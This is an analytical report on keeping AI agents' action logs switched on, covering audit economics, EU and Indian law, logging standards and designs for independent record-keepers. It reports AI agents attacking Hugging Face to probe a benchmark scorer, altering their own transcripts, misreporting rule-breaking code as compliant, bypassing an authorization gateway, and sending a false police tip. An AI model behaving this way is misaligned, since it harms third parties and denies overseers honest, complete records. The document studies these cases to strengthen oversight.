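Not all newer models refuse orders to delete the log, and a principal who can both give that order and choose the model can pick one that complies. It is safer to give the agent no access to its own log, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

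### What happened when police officers controlled the camera

The closest evidence on people comes from police body cameras. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras are driven by officer discretion* (Ariel and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten randomised trials that compared police shifts with and without cameras. On average, cameras made no difference to how often officers used force. Officers were supposed to record every encounter with the public and announce the recording, but at some sites they chose for themselves when to record.

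Where officers followed the instructions, they used force 37% less often on shifts with cameras than on shifts without. Where they chose when to record during camera shifts, they used force 71% more often on those shifts. At sites that ignored the instructions on both kinds of shift, the use of force did not differ between them.

The comparison is consistent with the argument against the switch, but it is weak evidence. The study randomized which shifts had cameras, but not whether officers used discretion. Police departments that follow a research protocol may also have better supervisors, which alone could explain why their officers use less force. With ten sites split into three groups, one unusual site could change the result. It is also unclear why discretion would increase the use of force. Officers may have switched the camera on only once an encounter was turning violent, and switching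 it on then may have made the encounter worse.

Later research on cameras has been less encouraging. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) followed more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The department required officers to record most encounters, so limiting discretion evidently does not guarantee a benefit. In *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force. Their comparison of the studies suggested that restricting discretion may reduce force, but they asked for more research on that point.

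The trials measured how officers behaved, but an agent's log matters at least as much for what outsiders can prove afterwards. The case against discretion is simpler here, because outsiders can't use footage that an officer never recorded, whether or not the camera would have changed the officer's conduct.

### Keeping every log and reading a few

The most practical argument for letting the principal switch off the trail is that most runs are harmless. A firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day will look at almost none of them again, so requiring a record of every one seems wasteful.

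Principals may switch off the log for harmful runs as well as harmless ones. In the example of 10,000 runs, 100 were harmful, and principals switched off the log for 90 of those and 990 of the harmless runs. The remaining logs cover 8,910 harmless runs and 10 harmful ones. An auditor who read all of them would conclude that about 1 run in 900 does harm, when the true rate is 1 in 100.

The auditor also can't rely on the agents to report which runs went wrong. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a laboratory study of coding agents that could cheat on software tests, 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. Those agents could not tamper with their logs, so the logs still showed what they had done.

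Auditors can, however, save a lot of work by checking runs at random. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when occasional audits are enough. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a forbidden one. If it picks the forbidden one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it. The company that provides the agent commits in advance to a random procedure for choosing how to check the work, and the agent knows the rules and the odds.

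Economists have long argued that a large penalty can make up for rare inspections, since what deters an offender is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. With people, this works only up to a point, because nobody can pay more than they own. An AI agent's provider writes the objective that training rewards, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. In simplified form, the share of runs it has to audit is:

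```
             gain from the violation - cost of hiding it
share  =  -------------------------------------------------
             chance that the evidence survives × penalty
```

Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation, loses none by hiding it, and loses 1,000 if caught. If the evidence always survives, the provider needs to audit 1% of runs to deter the violation. If the evidence survives half the time, the provider needs to audit 2%, and if it survives one time in a hundred, every run. If the evidence never survives, no penalty or number of audits is enough.

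Gans and Holden identify three conditions for rare audits to deter every type of agent: the evidence must survive, the agent must be unable to find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task. If an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, the provider has to make the violation less attractive or increase what the agent loses by concealing it. The provider could, for example, give the agent some credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution.

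Extra audits deter some agents, but those that still break the rules put more effort into hiding it, so the share of violations that audits catch may fall.

The model is about agents and their providers, but Gans and Holden note that its mechanisms also apply to people. An off switch lets a principal ensure, with almost no effort, that no evidence survives in the principal's own log. If the principal can use the switch at will, a regulator who audits 1% of that log deters very little, however large the fine. A record kept by a second writer would restore some deterrence, because the principal can't switch it off.

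Because most runs are harmless, an auditor has good reason to read only a few logs, but the auditor must choose which ones after the agents have acted, so the principal must keep them all. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and real agents may not weigh penalties as rationally as those assumptions require. Gans and Holden warn that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options.

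### What OpenAI's records revealed about the July attack

An incident at OpenAI shows how much people can learn from a large set of records. In July 2026 the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

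Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what had happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, a research group. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

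From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They already had a way to produce the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hugging Face's own records showed the intrusion, but an investigator with only those records would have had little chance of discovering this motive.

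Wijk and colleagues also used the two sets of records to check completeness. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity.

The records had weaknesses that more logging would not have fixed. At least 20% of the agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out changes to the message board itself, because agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it before OpenAI made the copy the investigators used.

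OpenAI's scorer never performed the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Gans and Holden apply their model to the incident and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. The penalty was too small, because a disqualified agent could lose only the credit for a task that it often couldn't complete anyway. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, so the agents could benefit from finding out about it.

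The investigation also shows how much influence a custodian has without switching anything off. OpenAI defined the period under investigation, agreed the list of seven questions, chose which data to supply and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, including some from the earlier set. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight*, the false entries and the way the agents had organised their work became clear only on the third visit.

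OpenAI seems to have cooperated with the investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that, apart from the redactions they note, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions, and that they took no payment beyond free use of its models. They also write that they were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting the report, though they stand by their conclusions. A less cooperative company could have supplied only the first 285 transcripts.

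### A false tip that went unnoticed for two months

The agents' transcripts didn't help Hugging Face during the attack. OpenAI has automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. MINT Research reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even a complete log can't help stop an incident if nobody reads it until afterwards, though it can help explain what happened.

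A smaller case at Anthropic shows the same problem. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of misconduct by its model Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations involved, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

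The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. But a detective could have spent those two months on a false lead, or questioned somebody because of it. Anthropic identified the case afterwards, so it presumably had a record of the run, and removing the off switch would have made no difference here.

Even a company that searches its logs can miss what it is looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, and these contained a fourth case, from January. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, as many providers do with customers' data, nobody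 could have found the fourth case. It might also have stayed hidden if an outsider had not been expecting the files.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and judged only the same four cases serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

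At this scale, AI models have to do most of the reading, and they may share the faults of the agents they are checking. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the models' work at roughly $400,000 and ask how the investigators could have known that GPT-5.6 Sol was telling them the truth.

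More automatic monitoring doesn't solve this if people have to check what it flags. Jin, Sokol and Wagman's *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (2026) models a regulator with too few human reviewers and finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. The rate of false alarms then matters as much as the number of violations the system detects.

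Reading the trail afterwards is also only one form of oversight. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes it from watching an agent while it works and from limiting its permissions before it starts, and considers all three necessary. For the police tip, a limit on permissions would have taken the least effort. A rule requiring a person's approval before Claude submits a form to a public authority would have stopped the tip, and the approval request would have brought the run to a person's attention the same day.

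## What laws and standards say about disabling records

A rule about an agent's log can create any of four duties, which are easy to mistake for one another:

| Duty | What it requires | What a firm can do without breaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Building a system that can log | Leave the log off |
| Operation | Keeping the log on while the agent works | Delete the entries the same evening |
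| Retention | Keeping the entries that exist | Record nothing |
| Non-disablement | Using a system whose log nobody can switch off | Delete old entries, or act by a route the log doesn't cover |

Only a rule against disabling an audit trail directly settles whether a principal may switch it off. A requirement that a system be able to keep logs doesn't, because a system such as HashiCorp's Vault can log every request but starts with logging off. India forbids disabling the audit trail for company accounts, but the EU's AI Act doesn't expressly forbid it for agents.

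### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. If a firm buys an agent to email its documents, the software company is the provider and the firm is the deployer. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both.

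Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging. According to *Article 12*, the European Commission's online copy of the legal text, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must be able to cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and deployer need for their own monitoring.

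The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Those logs must be able to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. The provider of an agent that sorts job applications has no such list, so it must decide for itself whether an entry needs the agent's full query or only the name of the tool.

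Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) sets nearly the same rule for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws can change that period, and both articles name data protection law in particular. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

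Six months would be long enough for the auditor who asks in mid-June about an email from 4 March, because the log would have to be kept until early September. But six months is short for a dispute that reaches court. The Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in 2035 might have the documentation of how an agent was supposed to work but no log of what it did.

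Both retention duties apply only to logs under the party's control, and neither article requires a party to obtain a log that somebody else controls. The deployer may therefore have nothing to keep if the agent runs on the provider's servers and the provider stores the log, and the provider may have nothing to keep if the agent runs on the deployer's own machines.

Deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them, but none of the three logging articles gives those people a right to see the log.

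### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent is high-risk only if it meets the same tests as any other AI system. It can qualify as a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain machines or medical devices, or as such a product itself. It can also qualify if it is used in an area listed in Annex III. Examples given on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

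An agent in one of these areas is still exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and has to document its assessment.

An agent that looks up overdue accounts and emails documents to clients is therefore probably not high-risk, though it may become so if the firm uses it to decide who gets credit. The Act's logging articles may not apply to many ordinary uses that could still harm somebody, for example by sending a payment history to the wrong company.

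General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on how the provider describes its product. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. Read literally, the guidelines could make many general office agents high-risk.

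A firm can also take on a provider's duties by changing what an agent is for. If it buys a general office agent that isn't high-risk and sets it to rank job applicants, the Act may require the firm to meet the provider's obligations, including the Article 12 requirement that the system be able to record events automatically.

The exception for preparatory work is also narrow. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines do not treat a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. An agent that only collects CVs in a folder might qualify, but one that scores them would not.

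The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### When the duties begin

None of these logging duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, six days earlier (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives its history). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of that law, sets two new dates:

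- 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring and credit.
- 2 August 2028 for safety components and products under Annex I.

The lawmakers gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. They did not change the logging articles, 12 and 19, which keep their original wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new timetable was still in place on 21 October 2026, when an update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gave 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

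The Act will generally cover high-risk systems that were on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. If a company releases a hiring agent in November 2027 and never changes it much, the logging articles may never apply to it. Few agents stay the same for long, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

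### May a deployer switch the log off?

None of the three logging articles expressly forbids switching off the log. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log, and a system with an off switch meets that requirement. Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs that the system generates, but the system generates none while logging is off. Read literally, the articles allow a deployer to record nothing at all, even though deleting a log after a month would break the law.

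The best argument against this reading relies on the provider's instructions for use. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, and Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe, where relevant, how the deployer can properly collect, store and interpret the logs. If the instructions require the deployer to keep logging on, switching it off would probably breach Article 26(1).

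This gives the provider a great deal of influence over whether there is a duty to keep the log running. A cautious provider might write "logging must remain on whenever the agent can take actions". A provider that wants to please customers might describe the log as optional, which would give its deployers a much better defence for switching it off. A regulator could still argue that a deployer can't monitor an agent without any record, but the deployer might answer that an employee watches the agent while it works.

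Removing the logging code may be legally riskier for a deployer than using a switch. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A deployer that edits the harness so that it can no longer log would affect compliance with Article 12 and, if the system remains high-risk, could become subject to the provider's obligations. A deployer that uses a switch the provider planned for would probably avoid those obligations, even though the auditor would be missing the same entries.

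The Act sets a clear duty to document use only for police who use a high-risk system to identify people from existing recordings. Article 26 requires them to document each use in the police file and to show that documentation to the supervisory authorities on request, excluding sensitive operational data. The Act has no similar requirement for high-risk agents in general, which makes it harder to read Article 26(6) as a general duty to keep logging switched on.

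Refusing to give the authorities a log is riskier for a company than switching the log off, unless the authorities treat a missing log as a breach in itself. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities, and the Commission's AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on the companies it supervises directly until they answer a formal request for information. But penalties can't recover entries that the agent never logged, so a company with something to hide would have a reason to switch off the log early.

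The Commission may settle some of this in the guidelines that the amended Act requires it to issue on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Those articles contain all the relevant rules except Article 19. A sentence on whether deployers may disable logging would remove most of the doubt, although the guidelines would not bind the courts.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Someone whose assistant sorts photos at home may therefore switch off the log without breaching Article 26, even in the unlikely event that the assistant counts as high-risk.

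### The AI AGENT Act in the US Senate

U.S. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal law on consumers' AI agents, the AI AGENT Act. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill. The record for the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists this version as introduced, so it is not law.

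The bill is mainly about competition, and its official purpose includes making it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. In his summary of the June draft, Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists four aims: agents should have open and secure access to online platforms, owe their users a duty of loyalty, protect users' data, and be easy to replace with a competitor's agent.

A duty of loyalty would make an agent's log more valuable to its user. In the earlier example of a travel agent program that books a more expensive affiliated hotel, the traveller could sue for disloyalty but would need to show which hotels the program had found and left out. If the travel company can switch off the log, the traveller may have no evidence. A company might also cite the bill's limits on using personal data as a reason to record less. A law of this kind therefore needs to specify which records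 the company must keep for the user's benefit.

The June draft would also leave out many of the people who might need a log. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, it covered agents acting for users on platforms for social media, e-commerce, personal finance or AI services with more than 50 million US users a month. A firm's agent that queries the firm's own customer database would probably not be covered. The agent would owe its duty of loyalty to its user, so that duty would not help a stranger whom the agent harmed on the user's instructions.

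### India's edit log for company accounts

The clearest ban on disabling a record comes from Indian accounting law. ICAI's *Manner of Books of Account to be Kept in Electronic Mode*, published by a branch of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, gives the current text of Rule 3(1) of the Companies (Accounts) Rules. A company that keeps its books with accounting software may only use software that does three things:

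1. It records an audit trail of every transaction.
2. It creates an edit log of each change to the books, with the date of the change.
3. It ensures "that the audit trail cannot be disabled".

Suppose a bookkeeper records a payment of 50,000 rupees to a supplier on 3 April and changes it to 5,000 on 10 April. The bookkeeper may make this correction, but the audit trail must show it. ICAI's *Audit Trail*, an article in the institute's journal, explains that such a trail records who made the change, when, and in which fields. The managing director can't have the trail switched off before the correction, because the company may not use software that allows the trail to be disabled.

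The duty to keep records falls on the company, which benefits when they are missing. A company can't excuse a missing log by pointing out that its software let users turn logging off, because choosing that software was itself a breach.

An outside auditor also checks compliance. According to Taxmann, an Indian legal publisher, the auditor must verify that the company cannot disable or tamper with the trail, that the trail ran throughout the year, and that it covers every transaction in the software. The second check in effect requires the company to keep the trail running, as well as buy suitable software.

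The rule took effect two years later than planned. ICAI's *Companies (Accounts) Amendment Rules, 2021* (2021) would have applied it to financial years starting on or after 1 April 2021. According to Deloitte's *Mandatory Accounting Audit trail feature*, the ministry had set out the requirement only on 24 March that year. It then postponed the rule twice, until 1 April 2023. A similar rule for agents would need a longer lead time, because many harnesses don't yet have a durable log to protect.

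Like any log with a single writer, the edit log India requires misses whatever that writer never enters. Taxmann notes that the auditor is responsible only for transactions in the accounting software and later changes to them. If the company pays a bribe in cash and never enters it, the accounts are false even though the edit log is complete. An administrator may also still be able to edit the underlying database after the off switch is removed from the software, which is one reason for the auditor to look for tampering as well.

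An audit trail is also easier to require for accounting than for agents, because a company's books are in a known place and an edit log adds little private information to them. An agent's full transcript can expose much more. Lawmakers who want to copy the Indian rule should therefore apply it to a short record of each consequential action, with details such as the time, tool, recipient and approval, and leave the rest of the transcript under ordinary privacy rules. They could also limit the rule to companies, as India does, so that it doesn't cover people doing their household accounts.

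### Standards for agents' logs

Technical standards often go into more detail than laws, but nobody has to follow them unless a law or a contract says so.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, wrote *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft hosted by the IETF, the internet standards body. It covers how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. API Evangelist, a site about the interfaces between programs, reports that the draft requires tamper-evident audit records. Each record must identify the agent, the party it acts for, the resource it requested and the decision on that request. It must also include an identifier that links related records, and evidence of the agent's security or risk status at the time.

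These fields would help an auditor trace an agent's action to the person behind it. The demand for tamper evidence goes further than the AI Act. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering, and argues that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have altered it unnoticed. That claim is too strong, because a log without such protection can still be persuasive when it agrees with someone else's records or counts against its owner. The writer is developing a tool that signs agents' logs.

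Tamper evidence is separate from the four duties, because a log that is switched off creates no records to tamper with. As with Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft, how well tamper evidence works depends heavily on who holds the hashes and keys.

The IETF draft is far from a binding rule. The July version expires on 7 January 2027, and its intended status is "Informational", so it would not be an internet standard even if the IETF published it. Aembit, which sells identity software, describes it as an early contribution that has not gone through full working-group consensus.

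Two other standards are closer to completion and more closely tied to the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and a model of the information to record. Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1.

On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, the last stage before publication. The European standard was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft. DIN, the German standards body, already labels the international standard "2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

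Europe also plans to adopt ISO/IEC 24970. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists a publication date of 14 June 2027 for the European version, less than six months before the AI Act's logging duties begin for hiring and credit systems. Providers who wait for the final text would have little time to change their products, especially if publication is delayed.

These standards could matter a lot even though they are voluntary. Once the EU recognises a standard for the AI Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Most providers will probably prefer that to working out alone what Article 12 means. But a standard for Article 12 mainly covers how a system should be able to log. Unless the standard goes further than the article does, a deployer could buy a compliant agent and still switch off its log.

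### Who else has to hold a record

A rule that keeps the log on is more useful if someone outside the deploying company also writes or holds a record. None of these rules clearly requires that:

| Rule | Main duty | Binding in December 2026? | Does it require a writer outside the deploying company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Capability | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
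| AI Act, Article 19 | Retention by the provider | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but a separate provider may hold the log |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Retention by the deployer | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| India's Rule 3(1) | Non-disablement | Yes, for companies that use accounting software | No, but an outside auditor checks the log |
| IETF identity draft | Tamper-evident records | No | Not among the requirements that API Evangelist lists |
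| ISO/IEC 24970 | Capability | No | Not in its published scope |

NIST's AU-5 control covers how an organisation responds when logging fails, but not whether someone may deliberately switch logging off. Another NIST control, AU-9, covers protecting the log from the people who run the system.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act comes closest to stopping a principal from disposing of the records, although only by accident. If a recruitment company rents a hiring agent that runs on the provider's servers, the provider writes the log and must keep it for at least six months. The recruitment company then can't delete the log without the provider's help, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can also ask the provider for it. If the recruitment company runs the same agent on its own machines, it may hold the only copy. The applicant's chance of learning what happened would therefore depend on where the software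 ran, which the applicant can't choose and may never find out.

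## How control of the log can be divided

A company, its customers and its regulator can arrange for someone other than the principal to keep a record. They can also divide the power to switch the log off. For example, the principal might be allowed to hide what an agent read but not the fact that it read something, or might need someone else's consent to pause the log. These limits work best when someone else also keeps a record, because a principal who runs the only system that writes the log can get around them.

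### Five candidates for a second writer

| Second writer | What it sees | What it misses | Who can put pressure on it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway run by another team | Tool calls that pass through it, with their details | Calls that go around it | The management it shares with the principal | Another copy of the details inside the firm |
| The model provider | The prompts and the model's replies | Whether an action took place | Paying customers, courts and governments | High, since prompts contain much of what the agent read |
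| The service that receives the action | What actually arrived | The instruction behind it, and what the agent did elsewhere | The principal, if it is a large customer | Low, since the service already has the content |
| An independent log operator | Whatever others send it, often only hashes | Whatever nobody sends | Whoever pays it | Low, apart from times and volumes |
| Trusted hardware | What the protected program does | Other programs, and events outside the machine | The chip maker, and the machine's owner, who can unplug it | Low, if only the protected program can read the data |

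A gateway is the easiest option to set up, because the principal's own organisation can do it. *aiAuthZ* runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials and decides whether to allow each tool call, adding at most 0.03 milliseconds per call. By default it returns only its decision and the harness runs the tool, so the gateway's log can prove that it allowed an email, but not that the email was sent.

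Agents can also bypass a gateway. In tests of *aiAuthZ* with two agent programs that still had command-line, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The operator can check for such tools, or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep passwords on the gateway, which adds them only to calls it has approved. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no password to use. But a principal who administers the gateway can undo these measures.

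A model provider could supply evidence without storing every prompt. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a "route receipt" that records how the provider handled a request, including the route the customer asked for, the one it got, the time, and whether the request finished. An auditor could use these receipts to count how often a harness had called the model, which would make it harder to hide a whole run.

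An independent log operator is only as independent as its funding. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors by who controls and pays them:

- Grade 0: people who review their own work.
- Grade 1: a second team under the same management.
- Grade 2: an outside organisation that the audited party pays.
- Grade 3: a body that someone else appoints and pays, with access it can enforce.

The same scale suits log operators. A gateway team would get grade 1, an operator hired by the principal grade 2, and one appointed by a regulator grade 3. Someone should also check what the operator's staff do. Google Cloud, for instance, offers customers a log of its employees' access to customer content.

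An operator that receives only hashes learns little about anyone, but its seal can carry legal weight. *Mandato* (2026) describes an agent log that periodically has a hash of its latest entries sealed and timestamped. In the planned version, a provider with "qualified" status under EU law would seal the hashes, giving them a legal presumption of integrity. *Mandato* also says auditors can verify completeness without trusting the operator. They can do so only for decisions that reached the log, because a log with a single writer can't prove that the writer left nothing out.

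Trusted hardware can make the harness's own log entries more credible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the hardware works. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory, so even the operating system can't read it, and computes a hash of the program's code and configuration. An outsider sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and the hash. If the hash matches a published version of the harness, the outsider knows the principal did not start a modified one that skips entries. But the principal can still run an ordinary harness on another machine.

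*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses this hardware to protect the auditor's program. An AI auditor runs in the protected area and queries the data through a separate program on hardware that the data's owner owns or trusts. Both sides can inspect the auditor's source code, and the auditor keeps nothing after the session. A regulator could use such an auditor to check whether every payment was approved, without receiving any client's name.

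When one company's agent delegates work to another's, the two companies' logs also have to refer to each other. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard format for this is in wide use yet.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

A service that receives an agent's request sees exactly what arrived. Juan Figuera's *Notarized Agents*, a draft dated 30 May 2026, describes Sello, a protocol that turns what the service sees into evidence. Sello lets an agent's owner find out what the agent did without trusting the agent or the company that runs it.

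The owner first creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the agent's authorization token, the credential that the agent shows to services. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute another key. Suppose the agent now asks a service to make a payment:

1. The service checks the issuer's signature and reads the owner's public key from the token.
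2. It makes the payment or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so that only the owner can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key, which neither the agent nor the owner has.
6. It sends the signed receipt to a public log, which stores it in a Merkle tree and returns a proof that the receipt is there.

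To retrieve the receipts, the owner computes a hash of the token and queries the log for every receipt labelled with that hash. For each one, the owner checks the log's proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

These checks prove that each receipt is genuine, but not that the owner has received all of them. If twenty receipts match and the log returns ten, all ten will pass. Figuera identifies three possible causes. The log's operator may hold receipts back, the search index may not cover the token's hash, or the owner may search one log when the receipts are in another. There are also three remedies:

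- **Signed answers.** The log signs a statement that its answer includes every match among its first N entries. A dishonest operator can still leave one out, but if the missing receipt turns up later, the signed statement proves that the answer was false.
- **A full search.** The owner downloads the whole log and searches it. A receipt takes 467 bytes, so a billion of them would fill about 467 GB. A regulator could manage that, but most individuals could not.
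- **Several logs.** Services send each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner searches them all. Hiding a receipt then requires every log that received it to cooperate.

The first version of Sello guarantees none of these. Even if it did, they would find only receipts that services had submitted, and an agent that never calls a participating service leaves none.

Sello is designed to protect owners from their agents, so it needs changes when the owner is the one being audited. The owner can't delete receipts from the public log or forge a service's signature, which already removes much of the power to switch the record off. But only the owner can read the receipts, and an owner who deliberately loses the private key makes them permanently unreadable. An owner who also controls the token's issuer could leave out the public key, so services would have no key to encrypt receipts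 with.

Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, who could then read it without the owner's cooperation. Services would have to reject tokens without the necessary keys. Figuera has not built this extension.

Receipts take little computing time to create and check. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and at the measured speed an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These figures exclude the time needed to reach a real public log. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and according to Figuera's draft, adoption in 2026 is zero. Adoption might grow if regulators required receipts, if payments depended on them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them.

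### NIST's rules for people with access to the log

NIST's *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen people when it detects any of these. It counts log settings as audit information, so the rule also covers an unauthorised change to the off switch. Further enhancements divide control among the staff. Open Security Architecture's *AU-09 Protection of Audit Information* lists which of them belong to NIST's baselines, the sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact:

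| Enhancement | What it requires | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Storing records on a physically different system from the one under audit | High |
| 4 | Letting only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate and high |
| 5 | Getting two people's approval to move or delete chosen records | None |
| 6 | Giving chosen privileged users read-only access | None |

NIST's reason for enhancement 4 is that privileged users who are themselves being audited may inhibit the audit or change its records. But the organisation chooses the subset of privileged users, and the wording allows it to include a manager whose agents the log is meant to check.

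Enhancement 5 covers moving and deleting records, but not stopping the log. A firm could therefore require two people to approve deleting existing entries but let one administrator stop new ones from being recorded. For agents, two people should also have to approve stopping or filtering the log, switching it from fail-closed to fail-open, or destroying its encryption keys. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion.

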